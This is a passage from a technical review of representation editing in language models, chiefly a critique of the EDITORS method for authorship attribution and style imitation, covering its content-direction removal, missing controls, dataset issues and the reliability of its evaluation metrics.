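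*ReFT* also proposed a simpler variant, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction of Rh and can write to arbitrary directions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes LoReFT with r = 4 as a competitive baseline on AxBench. This version has about 32,800 trainable numbers for hidden states with 4,096 entries, compared with 4,097 for a trained steering vector. The later extensions that *HEFT* lists include FedReFT, which trains such edits across separate data holders, and CS-ReFT, which tries to keep several learned skills from interfering with one another.

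Learned edits assume that the training objective rewards only the attribute. This assumption fails when the objective also rewards Wells's time machines, just as it failed for the style adapter in section 2. Similarly, *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses LoReFT to adapt a model to new tasks and observes that nothing in the formula keeps the edit away from the directions that govern refusal of harmful requests. Keeping a learned edit out of a subspace requires a separate constraint, such as the removal of content directions in EDITORS.

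## Removing content directions so that a model learns authorship

The training objective in authorship attribution rewards a model for recognising an author's favourite subjects. EDITORS tries to prevent this. Wang and colleagues first estimate which directions in the hidden states a model uses for content, then block those directions while training an adapter to identify authors. The resulting model was more accurate than a plainly fine-tuned one on every benchmark they tried. It is much less clear that blocking the directions caused the improvement, because EDITORS also changes the training schedule.

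### From passages to content directions

For attribution, the method has four stages:

1. An adapter learns to name the authors of the training passages in the ordinary way. This short first run is the warm-up.
2. GPT-4o mini rewrites every training passage as a list of neutral facts.
3. A second adapter, the content adapter, starts from the unmodified base model and learns to predict the text of these facts. For each weight matrix it modifies, SVD extracts the k input directions to which it responds most.
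4. The first adapter resumes training on the original passages and author names, with the content directions removed from its inputs.

The finished model consists of the base model, the removal and the adapter from stage 4. The content adapter plays no further part.

The stage 2 prompt specifies "neutral, styleless atomic facts" that keep all names and avoid figurative language. In Wang and colleagues' example from E. Phillips Oppenheim's novel *Jeanne of the Marshes*, a tense conversation becomes statements such as "Forrest said that trouble had already arrived for him." But another statement keeps Oppenheim's phrase "developed in a remarkable manner" word for word, so the content adapter also learns a little of the authors' wording.

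All the adapters modify the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a token draws information from, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. Let W be one of these matrices, x its input, and V a matrix whose columns are the k content directions for W. In stage 4 and whenever the model is in use, the calculation is

x′ = x − VVᵀx

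h = (W + ΔW)x′

where ΔW is the correction from the authorship adapter. The first line is the removal of a projection from section 1, applied to k directions at once.

The adapters in the main experiments have rank 8, so there are at most eight content directions for each matrix. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has hidden states with 4,096 entries, so the edit removes at most 0.2% of the dimensions at each matrix. The paper does not give the value of k used for the main results.

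### An inexact shortcut

The method is supposed to remove the right singular vectors of BA, the content adapter's correction. To avoid decomposing a matrix as large as W, the released procedure applies SVD to the small factor A alone, after discarding any part of A that B cancels. The rows of A then span the same subspace as the rows of BA, so the shortcut is exact if the method uses every direction. If it uses only the top k, SVD of A and SVD of BA can select different directions, because B may stretch some far more than others.

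For example, let A = [3 0 0; 0 1 0] and B = [1 0; 0 10]. The leading direction of A is the first axis, but the leading direction of BA = [3 0 0; 0 10 0] is the second. The main formula and the shortcut therefore remove different axes when k = 1, but the same plane when k = 2.

Wang and colleagues observe that the choice of solver makes no difference when one keeps all directions, but they also recommend the SVD of A when one keeps fewer. An exact calculation would take little more computation. One can factor B as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and apply SVD to the small matrix RA.

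### What the model can still read

The model gives the author's name after the passage, and at that position it can get information about the passage only through attention. The value matrices no longer take input from the content directions, so no head can carry the information in those directions to the answer. Removing the content directions therefore has a larger effect than their small number suggests.

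However, the removal does not change the residual stream itself, so the perceptrons still read the full hidden states. They can write the same information along other directions, where attention in the next layer can read it. Deflation also leaves in place any feature that is only correlated with the removed ones, as the comparison with LEACE in section 4 showed. Wang and colleagues intend the intervention to be partial so that the model keeps enough content to understand the passage.

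More seriously, these may not be the right content directions. The content adapter learns from the facts of all authors together, and no step selects content that distinguishes one author from another. The directions that help most with predicting the facts are presumably those useful across the whole corpus, for names, reported speech, common events or the flat sentences that GPT-4o mini produces. Wells is one of thirty authors, so a direction for time machines could easily fall outside the top eight, even though EDITORS should block that kind of clue.

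### Datasets and accuracy

The three main datasets cover literature, blogs and news:

| Dataset | Authors | Training passages | Test passages | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg30 | 30 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 700 words |
| Blogs50 | 50 | 42,874 | 5,346 | 161 words |
| CCAT50 | 50 | 4,000 | 750 | 504 words |

For Gutenberg30, Wang and colleagues selected, from authors with at least five available books, the thirty whom an untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised least often. No book contributes passages to both training and test data, so a model cannot succeed just by remembering the characters of one novel. CCAT50 contains Reuters articles on companies and industry. The news and blog data are split by category, but Wang and colleagues do not explain what the categories are for CCAT50, which is already a single broad category. CCAT10 and Blogs10 are random subsets with ten authors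 each.

The comparison includes several earlier methods. BertAA (Fabien et al., 2020) fine-tunes BERT with one output per author. STAR, from *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023), is an encoder trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. Its training data included blogs and books from Project Gutenberg. StyleEmbedding and StyleDistance are encoders designed to ignore content. The prompting method, from *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024), directs a model's attention to linguistic features. All scores are percentages of test passages attributed to the right author.

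| Method | Gutenberg30 | CCAT50 | Blogs50 | CCAT10 | Blogs10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EDITORS | 82.33 | 80.40 | 83.80 | 96.33 | 95.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning | 75.67 | 67.33 | 65.33 | 86.00 | 93.67 |
| STAR | 53.30 | 67.33 | 65.43 | 91.75 | 73.40 |
| BertAA | 42.76 | 65.72 | 59.69 | 84.00 | 65.40 |
| StyleDistance | 11.67 | 8.00 | 15.40 | 20.60 | 52.33 |
| StyleEmbedding | 5.00 | 4.28 | 15.60 | 18.20 | 40.67 |
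| GPT-4, linguistic prompt | – | – | – | 57.80 | 68.00 |

GPT-4 has no scores for the larger sets because the reference passages for 30 or more authors did not fit in its context window. With the same prompt, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3.5-27B reached 57.00% on CCAT10 and less than 40% on Blogs10. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a better prompting method that reached about 85% on film reviews and blogs with ten candidate authors, using Llama3-70B and one known text per author.

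### Where the 29 points come from

The abstract of the EDITORS paper reports a lead of "up to 29%" over the strongest existing baseline. This is a difference in percentage points on Gutenberg30, where STAR scored 53.30 and EDITORS 82.33. Plain fine-tuning scored 75.67, so replacing STAR with a fine-tuned Llama accounts for 22.37 of the 29.03 points, and everything specific to EDITORS accounts for the other 6.66. The abstract's comparison excludes plain fine-tuning because Wang and colleagues count it as a baseline of their own, not an existing one.

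STAR was at a disadvantage on this dataset because encoders of its kind usually read at most 512 tokens, well short of a 700-word passage, while the Llama runs allowed 1,000. The length limit probably matters more than any confusion of style with content. When Wang and colleagues applied EDITORS to BERT, accuracy on Gutenberg30 was 43.57%, less than a point above BertAA.

On CCAT50 and Blogs50, plain fine-tuning does no better than STAR, and EDITORS beats both by 13 and 18 points. But the table omits stronger competing methods. In *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022) obtained 76.68% on CCAT50 with a classifier that uses short sequences of characters and parts of speech, and they cite an earlier network that scored 83.2%. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and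 Grieve (2025) trained a separate copy of the small model GPT-2 on each author and chose the author whose copy found a text most predictable. This method scored 74.9% on CCAT50 and 83.6% on Blogs50, where it almost equaled EDITORS, which used a much larger model.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the methods either, because the studies split the data differently and selected different bloggers. Such choices can change scores substantially. Tyo and colleagues report that their BERT classifier scored 64.3% on Blogs50 before they removed duplicate posts and 74.95% afterwards.

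The BertAA row is weak evidence for the same reason. Its CCAT50 score of 65.72 is identical to the one Tyo and colleagues published for BERT on their own split, and it is impossible on 750 passages, where 492 correct answers give 65.60% and 493 give 65.73%. The two blog scores match those Fabien and colleagues obtained with different authors and a random split. Wang and colleagues seem to have copied all three scores. Their average gain of 14.1 points for EDITORS with BERT uses this row as the baseline, so it reflects differences in the data as well as the effect of the method.

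### The missing control

If removing content directions makes the model better at attribution, one would expect removal to help even without the warm-up. Wang and colleagues tested this version, and it did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three main datasets:

| Training | CCAT50 | Blogs50 | Gutenberg30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.33 | 65.33 | 75.67 |
| Removal without warm-up | 66.80 | 62.07 | 73.30 |
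| Warm-up, then removal (EDITORS) | 80.40 | 83.80 | 82.33 |
| Warm-up, then the same training without removal | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The difference on CCAT50 is only four passages out of 750, but the losses on Blogs50 and Gutenberg30 are larger. Adding the warm-up then raises accuracy by 9 to 22 points. The warm-up is just plain fine-tuning on the same passages, so it is odd that it helps so much.

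Wang and colleagues explain that the warm-up preserves useful information about the task and the corpus, while the later stage reduces the model's reliance on content. This could be right, since an adapter might need content clues at first and benefit from losing them only after it has learned something about each author. But the second stage also starts a fresh learning-rate schedule, and training in two stages may suit these models better than one long run. The last row of the table would distinguish the two explanations. A score near 80% on CCAT50 would mean that removal contributed almost nothing there, whereas a score near 67% would support the paper's account.

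It is also unclear how many epochs, or passes through the data, plain fine-tuning ran for. On CCAT50, the content adapter trains for two epochs, the warm-up lasts two and the final stage lasts four. On the other datasets, the numbers are two, one and two. The paper gives plain fine-tuning "the same total number of training epochs" as EDITORS, which could mean six or eight for CCAT50 and three or five for the rest, depending on whether the content adapter counts. Its comparison with weight edits puts the total at eight without distinguishing the datasets.

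On either reading, plain fine-tuning went through the labelled passages at least as often as EDITORS did. Its lower scores are therefore unlikely to come from too little training, but they could come from too much, especially with only 80 training articles per journalist in CCAT50. Wang and colleagues do not state how long they trained the version that uses removal without warm-up. If they skipped the first stage, this version had a third less authorship training than EDITORS, and its scores in the table would understate what removal can do by itself.

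A second useful control would remove the same number of random directions as EDITORS removes, because blocking part of the input might reduce overfitting whatever the directions represent. *LEACE* included such a control when it erased part-of-speech information, but the EDITORS paper reports none for attribution.

It also reports no repeated training runs. A second run would produce a different model, because it would start from different random adapter weights and see the passages in a different order. Wang and colleagues justify omitting error bars by noting that a trained model always gives the same answer to the same passage, but this doesn't account for differences between runs.

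The plain fine-tuning scores are also somewhat doubtful. The published 65.33% is impossible on 5,346 test posts, because 3,492 correct answers give 65.32% and 3,493 give 65.34%. It equals 196 out of 300, and the other four Llama scores for plain fine-tuning also correspond to whole numbers out of 300, while EDITORS's scores on CCAT50 and Blogs50 do not. The baseline may therefore have been scored on smaller samples. On 300 passages, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is too small to explain an 18-point gap but comparable to the losses from removal without warm-up.

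### Six language models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other language models, using the same training settings for all of them. EDITORS scored higher than plain fine-tuning in all thirty cases. Such a uniform result is very unlikely to be luck, and it is good evidence that the complete recipe helps. The gains, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Model | CCAT10 | CCAT50 | Blogs10 | Blogs50 | Gutenberg30 | Average |
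|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.4 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 19.9 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 11.0 | 20.7 | 28.8 | 31.2 | 3.6 | 19.0 |

The averages overstate the typical gain. Qwen3.5-9B improved by 40 points on CCAT10 because plain fine-tuning scored only 52.50% there. It scored 74.40% on CCAT50, a harder task with five times as many candidate authors, so the ten-author run must have gone wrong. Excluding CCAT10, Qwen's average gain falls from 11.2 to 3.9 points.

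Blogs10 shows the same pattern. Plain fine-tuning scored between 91% and 94% with four of the models, and EDITORS improved on this by 2 points or less. With the two Gemma models, plain fine-tuning scored 64.52% and 67.27%, and EDITORS improved on this by more than 26 points. EDITORS scored between 92% and 96% with every model. Much of the largest improvement may therefore come from fixing training runs that failed under the shared settings. Restarting the training schedule could also fix them, without removing any content.

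Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more, perhaps because they have more redundant capacity. A model's average score under plain fine-tuning seems to be a better predictor of its gain than its size. The two Gemma models had the lowest such scores and gained the most, although one of them is among the smallest models in the table. Across all thirty comparisons, the average gain is 10.3 points, but the median is 6.5.

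Removing content directions improves accuracy least on literature. The average gain on Gutenberg30 is 3.4 points, compared with 16.0 on Blogs50, and Llama's gain of 6.7 points is the largest of the six. Mistral improves from 72.37% to 73.00%, or 19 more correct passages out of 3,000.

### Removing directions from the weights instead

Earlier methods remove directions from an adapter's weights instead of its inputs. Wang and colleagues tried two versions. The first trains an ordinary adapter for eight epochs and removes the content directions from its weights once, with no further training. The second removes them after every training step, so the adapter never responds to them. The outputs differ as follows:

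| Method | Output of the matrix |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Wx + ΔWx |
| Removal from the adapter's weights | Wx + ΔWx′ |
| EDITORS | Wx′ + ΔWx′ |

Removing the directions from the adapter's weights is the same as removing them from the adapter's input. The frozen matrix W still receives the full input, whereas EDITORS removes the directions from the input to both. For the input x = (2, 1, 5) from section 1 and the content direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), removal gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5). If one row of W is (1, 0, 1) and the matching row of ΔW is (0, 1, 0), the output is 8 with no removal, 6.4 with removal from the adapter only, and 5.2 with EDITORS. If the content coordinate of x rises from 2 to 5, x becomes (3.8, 3.4, 5) and the outputs become 12.2, 8.2 and 5.2, so only the EDITORS output is unaffected by the change in content.

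EDITORS was more accurate than both alternatives on all three main datasets. Removing the content directions once, after training, did much worse, particularly on Blogs50. Removing them at every step improved on plain fine-tuning, but by less than EDITORS did. Wang and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that timing matters, because an adapter that has already mixed style with content loses both when the directions are removed. However, the version with a single removal also leaves W unchanged, so timing is not the only difference.

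The second comparison is more informative. If that adapter also began with a warm-up, the comparison shows that blocking content in the frozen weights has an effect beyond that of the two-stage schedule, which would be the paper's best evidence for its causal claim. But the description does not specify how the adapter began, and if it started from zero, the warm-up could again explain the gap.

The distinction between activations and weights matters less than the paper's terminology suggests, because after training one can multiply (W + ΔW) by I − VVᵀ and store the result as a single matrix. The model then produces the same output as before with no extra computation.

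### The number of directions

In a separate experiment on attribution, Wang and colleagues trained content adapters of rank 16 and removed 4, 8 or all 16 directions. Accuracy rose with the number of directions removed. They interpret this as a sign that removing the whole content subspace works best.

The trend supports the view that removal contributes to the gain, since accuracy would have no obvious reason to depend on k if the schedule were responsible for all of it. But the experiment leaves out k = 0, a warm-up followed by the same training with nothing removed, which is the row missing from the table of controls. Without repeated runs, it is also hard to tell how much of the rise is noise.

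The experiment also gives little evidence about which directions matter. Because of the shortcut described above, the runs with k = 4 and k = 8 may not have removed the directions that the content adapter used most. Removing 16 directions counts as complete only because the adapter had rank 16. An adapter of rank 32 could yield twice as many, and accuracy might keep rising or start to fall as more were removed.

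### Does attribution benefit from ignoring content?

Wang and colleagues regard topic as an unreliable but still useful clue to authorship. They use the warm-up for attribution because words, topics and dates can help identify an author, and they think StyleEmbedding and StyleDistance performed poorly because they lose this information. They omit the warm-up for imitation because it made the model copy more and follow the requested content less.

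Huang and colleagues calculated how well each class of words predicts the author on its own. Content words, especially nouns, carried more information about the author than function words such as "the" and "of". Researchers in stylometry, the statistical study of style, have long assumed the opposite. Huang and colleagues had masked obvious markers of topic, but they divided the texts at random, so authors could write about the same things in the training and test data, which would make nouns better predictors.

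Removing content should therefore help mainly when authors change their subjects. Tyo and colleagues describe a test of this, the topic confusion task, in which one author writes about the first topic and another about the second in the training data, and they swap topics in the test data. A model that relies on topic will tend to name the wrong author. Tyo and colleagues also provide splits of CMCC, a collection of 756 texts by 21 authors, in which the test topics are new. Their BERT classifier's score fell from 60.32% on an ordinary split to 49.21% on new topics, while the score of the classifier based on short sequences fell only from 86.51% to 82.54%.

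If EDITORS works as intended, it should outperform plain fine-tuning by a wider margin on such splits than on ordinary ones. The paper reports no such experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a direct test of how much attribution depends on style, and call for benchmarks that control content better. Splitting Gutenberg30 by book comes closest to such a test, but authors often write about similar subjects from one book to the next.

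### Unmasking anonymous writers

Better attribution also makes it easier to identify people who write anonymously. Wang and colleagues mention surveillance, impersonation and unfounded accusations among possible misuses, and say that their model's output should be treated as evidence of authorship, not proof.

EDITORS needs a fixed list of candidates and, in these experiments, at least 80 known texts from each, so it suits a dispute among a few prolific writers better than a search of the internet. Other methods need much less. In *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer*, STAR picked the right author among 1,616 Reddit users 80% of the time with eight texts per user on each side of the comparison, and 21% of the time with one. None of these users were in its training data.

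Average accuracy may mean very little to someone facing an accusation. The method of Huang and colleagues identified 74.9% of CCAT50 articles correctly, but the rate for individual journalists ranged from 14% to 100%. BertAA's overall accuracy was 65.4%, but Fabien and colleagues found that it never identified some bloggers. If the real author is not on the list of candidates, EDITORS would most likely still name one of them, because its prompt asks only for a name. Nothing in the answer would show that all the candidates are innocent, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how confident the model is in its answers.

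## How the reported gains are measured

Researchers can check an attribution against the passage's actual author, but they have no correct answer for an imitation, because nobody knows how Jack London would have told a story he never wrote. They therefore score imitations indirectly, with classifiers, word overlap and other language models as judges, and each of these scores can improve without the imitation getting better.

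### The imitation experiment

For imitation, Wang and colleagues train Llama-3.1-8B to write an author's passages given only the author's name, while removing the content directions described in section 5. At test time, the prompt also contains a one-sentence summary, such as "A missing item is found by careful thinking, not force." GPT-5 wrote seven of these summaries, and the model writes one passage per summary for each of the 30 authors, 210 in total. They run the experiment three times with different random seeds. The training prompts contain no summaries, so any ability to follow them must come from the base model and survive fine-tuning.

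The main results use four scores:

- **Style recognition** is the average accuracy of six classifiers that pick the author from the 30 candidates. Guessing would give 3.3%.
- **Content preservation** is the average rating by GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-27B, from 1 to 5, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100.
- **BLEU** measures how many sequences of one to four words an output shares with the author's training passages. Translation researchers want a high BLEU, but here a high value suggests copying.
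- **Self-BLEU** measures the same overlap with the other outputs for that author, so a low value means more varied output.

StyleTunedLM fine-tunes a model directly on the authors' texts. ASTRAPOP and StoryTrans are methods for rewriting an existing text in another author's style.

| Method | Style recognition | Content preservation | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDITORS | 55.08 | 68.16 | 27.42 | 13.14 |
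| EDITORS with warm-up | 54.10 | 39.23 | 45.64 | 21.07 |
| ASTRAPOP | 46.03 | 3.73 | 27.08 | 14.85 |
| StyleTunedLM | 44.34 | 59.63 | 47.18 | 20.54 |
| StoryTrans | 13.44 | 0.68 | 4.96 | 14.36 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.82 | 99.88 | 16.54 | 11.03 |

ASTRAPOP is the best baseline on style, but its output almost never tells the requested story. It is built to rewrite whole passages and was given a single sentence, so StyleTunedLM is the more informative comparison. EDITORS beats StyleTunedLM by 10.7 points on style and 8.5 on content. GPT-4 follows the summaries almost perfectly, but the classifiers rarely label its output as the target style. It dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of what prompting a current model would achieve.

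EDITORS also scores higher than StyleTunedLM on Blogs10 in style recognition (37.62% against 22.14%) and content preservation (94.29 against 86.43). The difference in BLEU nearly disappears on this dataset (35.02 against 36.62).

### More directions, and no warm-up

Removing more content directions had the effect Wang and colleagues intended. As k rose from 4 to 16, content preservation rose from 54.68 to 69.50 and BLEU fell from 29.40 to 25.14, while style recognition changed little.

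StyleTunedLM, which removes nothing, does not fit this trend. Its content score (59.63) and BLEU are both higher than those of EDITORS with k = 4, BLEU by 18 points. Either the first four directions account for nearly all of the reduction in BLEU, or some other difference between the two methods explains the gap. A run of EDITORS with k = 0 would settle this, but as with attribution, the paper does not include one.

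The warm-up, a period of ordinary training before the directions are removed, helped attribution but harmed imitation. Four epochs of ordinary training followed by four with removal gave a content score of 39.23 and a BLEU of 45.64, while removal in all eight epochs gave 68.16 and 27.42. Removing the directions afterwards evidently does not undo what the model learned from ordinary training.

In a second experiment, the model received no summary, only an author's name and the first five words of a passage. The warm-up raised style recognition from 56.50% to 59.82%, but it also raised BLEU, which here indicates copying, from 27.09 to 47.17. Choosing between the two versions by style recognition alone would have favored the one that copies more.

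### How much text the models copy

BLEU combines the shares p₁ to p₄ of an output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the training passages:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short outputs. If an output has g words and the training passage closest in length has r, with r > g, then BP = exp(1 − r/g). The penalty makes sense for translation, where a short output has probably left something out, but not for detecting copies. A model that copied 350 consecutive words of a 700-word training passage and stopped would have p₁ to p₄ equal to 1 and BP = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so its BLEU would be 37. StyleTunedLM's average is 47.18, although it copies no passages of that length.

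Measures of verbatim copying show this more directly. The longest run of text that StyleTunedLM copied is 51 characters, and the longest that EDITORS copied is 44. Copied runs of at least 25 characters from the target author's training passages make up 1.11% of StyleTunedLM's text and 0.74% of EDITORS's. EDITORS copies less, but the difference is much smaller than the 20-point gap in BLEU suggests. Because BLEU is averaged over many passages, it can also hide a single serious case of plagiarism. ASTRAPOP has a slightly lower BLEU than EDITORS, yet one of its outputs copies 1,934 characters in a row.

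Many of the shorter matches are probably common phrases. When Wang and colleagues searched the training passages of all 30 authors, the share of EDITORS's text in such runs rose from 0.74% to 4.64%, so most of the matching text comes from authors the model was not imitating. Authors also repeat themselves, and a good imitation should share some phrases with the original. The paper does not report the BLEU of an author's real, unseen passages against the training passages, which would be the natural point of comparison.

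Self-BLEU depends on the number of outputs, so its values for EDITORS in the two experiments are not comparable. EDITORS scores 24.35 without summaries, where each passage is compared with 29 others, and 13.14 with summaries, where each is compared with six. Self-BLEU also does not measure repetition within a passage. Wang and colleagues fault StyleTunedLM for repeating "we were together", but their own sample for Hamlin Garland contains "We were a band of outcasts" twice in close succession.

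### Imitations that beat the original

Four of the six style classifiers are EDITORS attribution models. The Llama-based one also blocks the same content directions as the generator, because Wang and colleagues reuse the content adapter. If such models were especially good at recognising each other's output, EDITORS's style score would be too high.

The experiment without summaries, which used 900 passages per method for the two fine-tuned models, shows little sign of this. The table shows the percentage of passages that each classifier attributed to the intended author, along with the classifier's accuracy on real passages.

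| Classifier | Real passages | EDITORS imitations | StyleTunedLM imitations | GPT-4 imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDITORS, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.33 | 59.33 | 56.56 | 18.00 |
| EDITORS, Mistral-7B | 73.00 | 56.11 | 55.11 | 15.45 |
| EDITORS, Gemma2-9B | 65.10 | 60.22 | 58.11 | 22.73 |
| EDITORS, Phi-4-mini | 53.37 | 55.22 | 52.11 | 27.82 |
| STAR | 53.30 | 40.89 | 35.56 | 20.46 |
| BertAA | 42.76 | 67.22 | 62.89 | 39.09 |

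EDITORS leads StyleTunedLM by an average of 2.2 points on its own four classifiers and 4.8 points on STAR and BertAA. If its own classifiers were biased in its favour, the larger lead would be on those four. The overall lead of 3.1 points is modest, given that a single classifier's accuracy on 900 passages has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

BertAA recognises 67.22% of EDITORS's imitations but only 42.76% of the real authors' passages. Removing content directions cannot be the main reason for this gap, because BertAA also recognises 62.89% of the imitations from StyleTunedLM, which does not remove them.

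Two outside tools, StyleDistance and StyleEmbedding, show the same pattern. On the passages with prescribed content, EDITORS scores highest with both, at 22.70% and 19.52% respectively, ahead of ASTRAPOP at 17.30% and 14.60%. But the tools correctly attribute only 11.67% and 5.00% of real passages. With StyleEmbedding, all five methods score higher than the real authors, including GPT-4 at 6.03%. Because the tools do little better than guessing on real passages, their scores are weak evidence that the generated text resembles an author's writing.

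One possible explanation is that a fine-tuned model uses an author's favourite expressions more consistently than the author did, which would make its passages easier to classify.

Topic may also give the author away. The real test passages come from books the classifiers had not seen, but the generator and the classifiers learned from the same books, so any names or places the generator reuses would be familiar to the classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that such clues matter. When they gave the Llama classifier neutral facts extracted from passages instead of the passages themselves, it still named the right author in 27.17% of cases on Gutenberg30, eight times the rate of guessing, though some of the original wording may have survived in the facts.

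Finally, the two sets of passages may differ in length. BERT-type models have a 512-token limit, so they may process only part of a real passage but all of a shorter imitation. The treatment of long texts can change results considerably. When Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared multilingual style tools on the same data in *STEB*, the top-ranked tool depended on whether they truncated long texts or averaged over chunks.

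### Do style tools measure style?

*STEB* is a benchmark for embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. It includes three of the tools that Wang and colleagues used. In the simplest version of one task, a tool is given a text and must choose between a second text in the same style and a third on the same topic in a different style. Accuracy on tasks of this kind was 44.23% for StyleDistance, 32.31% for StyleEmbedding and 14.08% for STAR. StyleDistance's training data included two of the eleven datasets, and without them its lead over StyleEmbedding shrinks to about two percentage points.

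Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested whether the tools can detect that two texts have the same author. When topic could help, STAR had an AUROC of 0.884 (0.5 is chance) and StyleEmbedding 0.794. When topic could not help, STAR fell to 0.583 and StyleEmbedding to 0.656. STAR evidently gets much of its accuracy from topic. The tools designed to ignore topic do better without it, but they do not recognise authors very well either.

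Other studies give mixed evidence on whether authorship embeddings measure style rather than content. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found a near-perfect correlation between StyleDistance and SADIRI, another authorship embedding, and concluded that SADIRI mainly captures style, because StyleDistance's training discourages the use of content. This argument depends on StyleDistance being independent of content, which the results above put in doubt. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), the feature most closely correlated with shifts in the embeddings for both Proust (r = 0.195) and Yourcenar (r = 0.212) was named entities, such as people and places, which are closer to topic than to style. Hand-picked features can have the same problem. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) reviews work by Mikros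 and Argiri, who found that many supposedly topic-neutral measures of style correlate with topic.

The clearest experiment uses translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different styles. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to recognise the translation and varied how much content the translations shared in the training data. They define the overlap as

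α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the style and I(C; S) is how much of it disappears once one knows which passage of the Bible the text translates. If each translation contributes 50 passages and α = 0.4, then 20 of them appear in every translation and 30 appear in only one. At α = 0, content alone reveals the style, and at α = 1 it reveals nothing.

With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on similar test data. On test data with fully shared content, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned mostly content, which testing only on similar data would not have revealed. A classifier trained at α = 1 was between 85.9% and 88.6% accurate on all the test sets.

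Gutenberg30 resembles the first case, because no two authors wrote the same books. The imitations with prescribed content resemble the second, because every author gets the same seven summaries. If all the models followed the summaries fully, a classifier that relied on topic would fail on their output. GPT-4 does follow them, and its recognition rate was 10.82%, compared with 23.93% when it could choose the topic. Part of GPT-4's low style score may therefore result from following the summaries. The rate for EDITORS fell only from 56.50% to 55.08%, which is encouraging, but it also followed the summaries less closely.

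Wang and colleagues could distinguish between the explanations with the tools they already have. They could cut real passages from unseen books to the length of the imitations and classify both in the same way. If BertAA then identified the author equally often for both, the original difference came from the set-up. Otherwise, they could retrain the classifiers on books that were not used to train the generator. If the imitations were then no longer identified more often than the real passages, the classifiers had been relying on names and topics from the shared training books. If the difference remained after both tests, that would suggest the imitations exaggerate the author's style, and counting each author's favourite expressions in real and generated passages could confirm it. They could also extract neutral facts from the imitations and run the classifiers on those alone to measure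 directly how much topic contributes.

### A lenient judge of content

The prompt for the content judges is lenient. After a note that the passage is long, it reads, "if it clearly mentions the summary idea anywhere, label it yes." A passage could therefore score well on both content and style with one sentence about the summary and the rest about the author's usual subjects. The sample for Garland received 5 out of 5 for a summary about a group that survives after getting stranded, but the published excerpt is about a band of outcasts dividing spoils and doesn't show anyone stranded.

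EDITORS's content score of 68.16 corresponds to an average rating of 3.7 out of 5. Wang and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the percentage of passages that an entailment detection model classifies as logically implying the summary. GPT-4 scores 16.18%, EDITORS 10.48%, StyleTunedLM 4.92%, ASTRAPOP 3.65% and StoryTrans 3.49%.

This measure is too strict to take literally. A story can illustrate that a child should tell the truth without implying it as a general statement, which is probably why GPT-4 scores so low. The measure also seems to produce false positives, since StoryTrans scores 3.49% even though the judges found almost none of the requested content in its output. StyleTunedLM scores hardly higher. But the two measures rank all five methods in the same order, so the conclusion that EDITORS follows summaries better than StyleTunedLM and worse than GPT-4 does not depend on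 the lenient prompt.

### AxBench and the prompting baseline

Research on steering has a similar problem, since inserting a concept is easy if the answer need not make sense. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set up a common test with 500 concepts. For each, a method gets up to 144 training examples and then steers answers to ten general instructions. GPT-4o mini rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

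3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. Detection is the AUROC for recognising the concept in a text.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
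| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting and fine-tuning far outperformed most steering methods. The difference of means was best at detecting concepts but poor at inserting them, and the probe was even worse at insertion.

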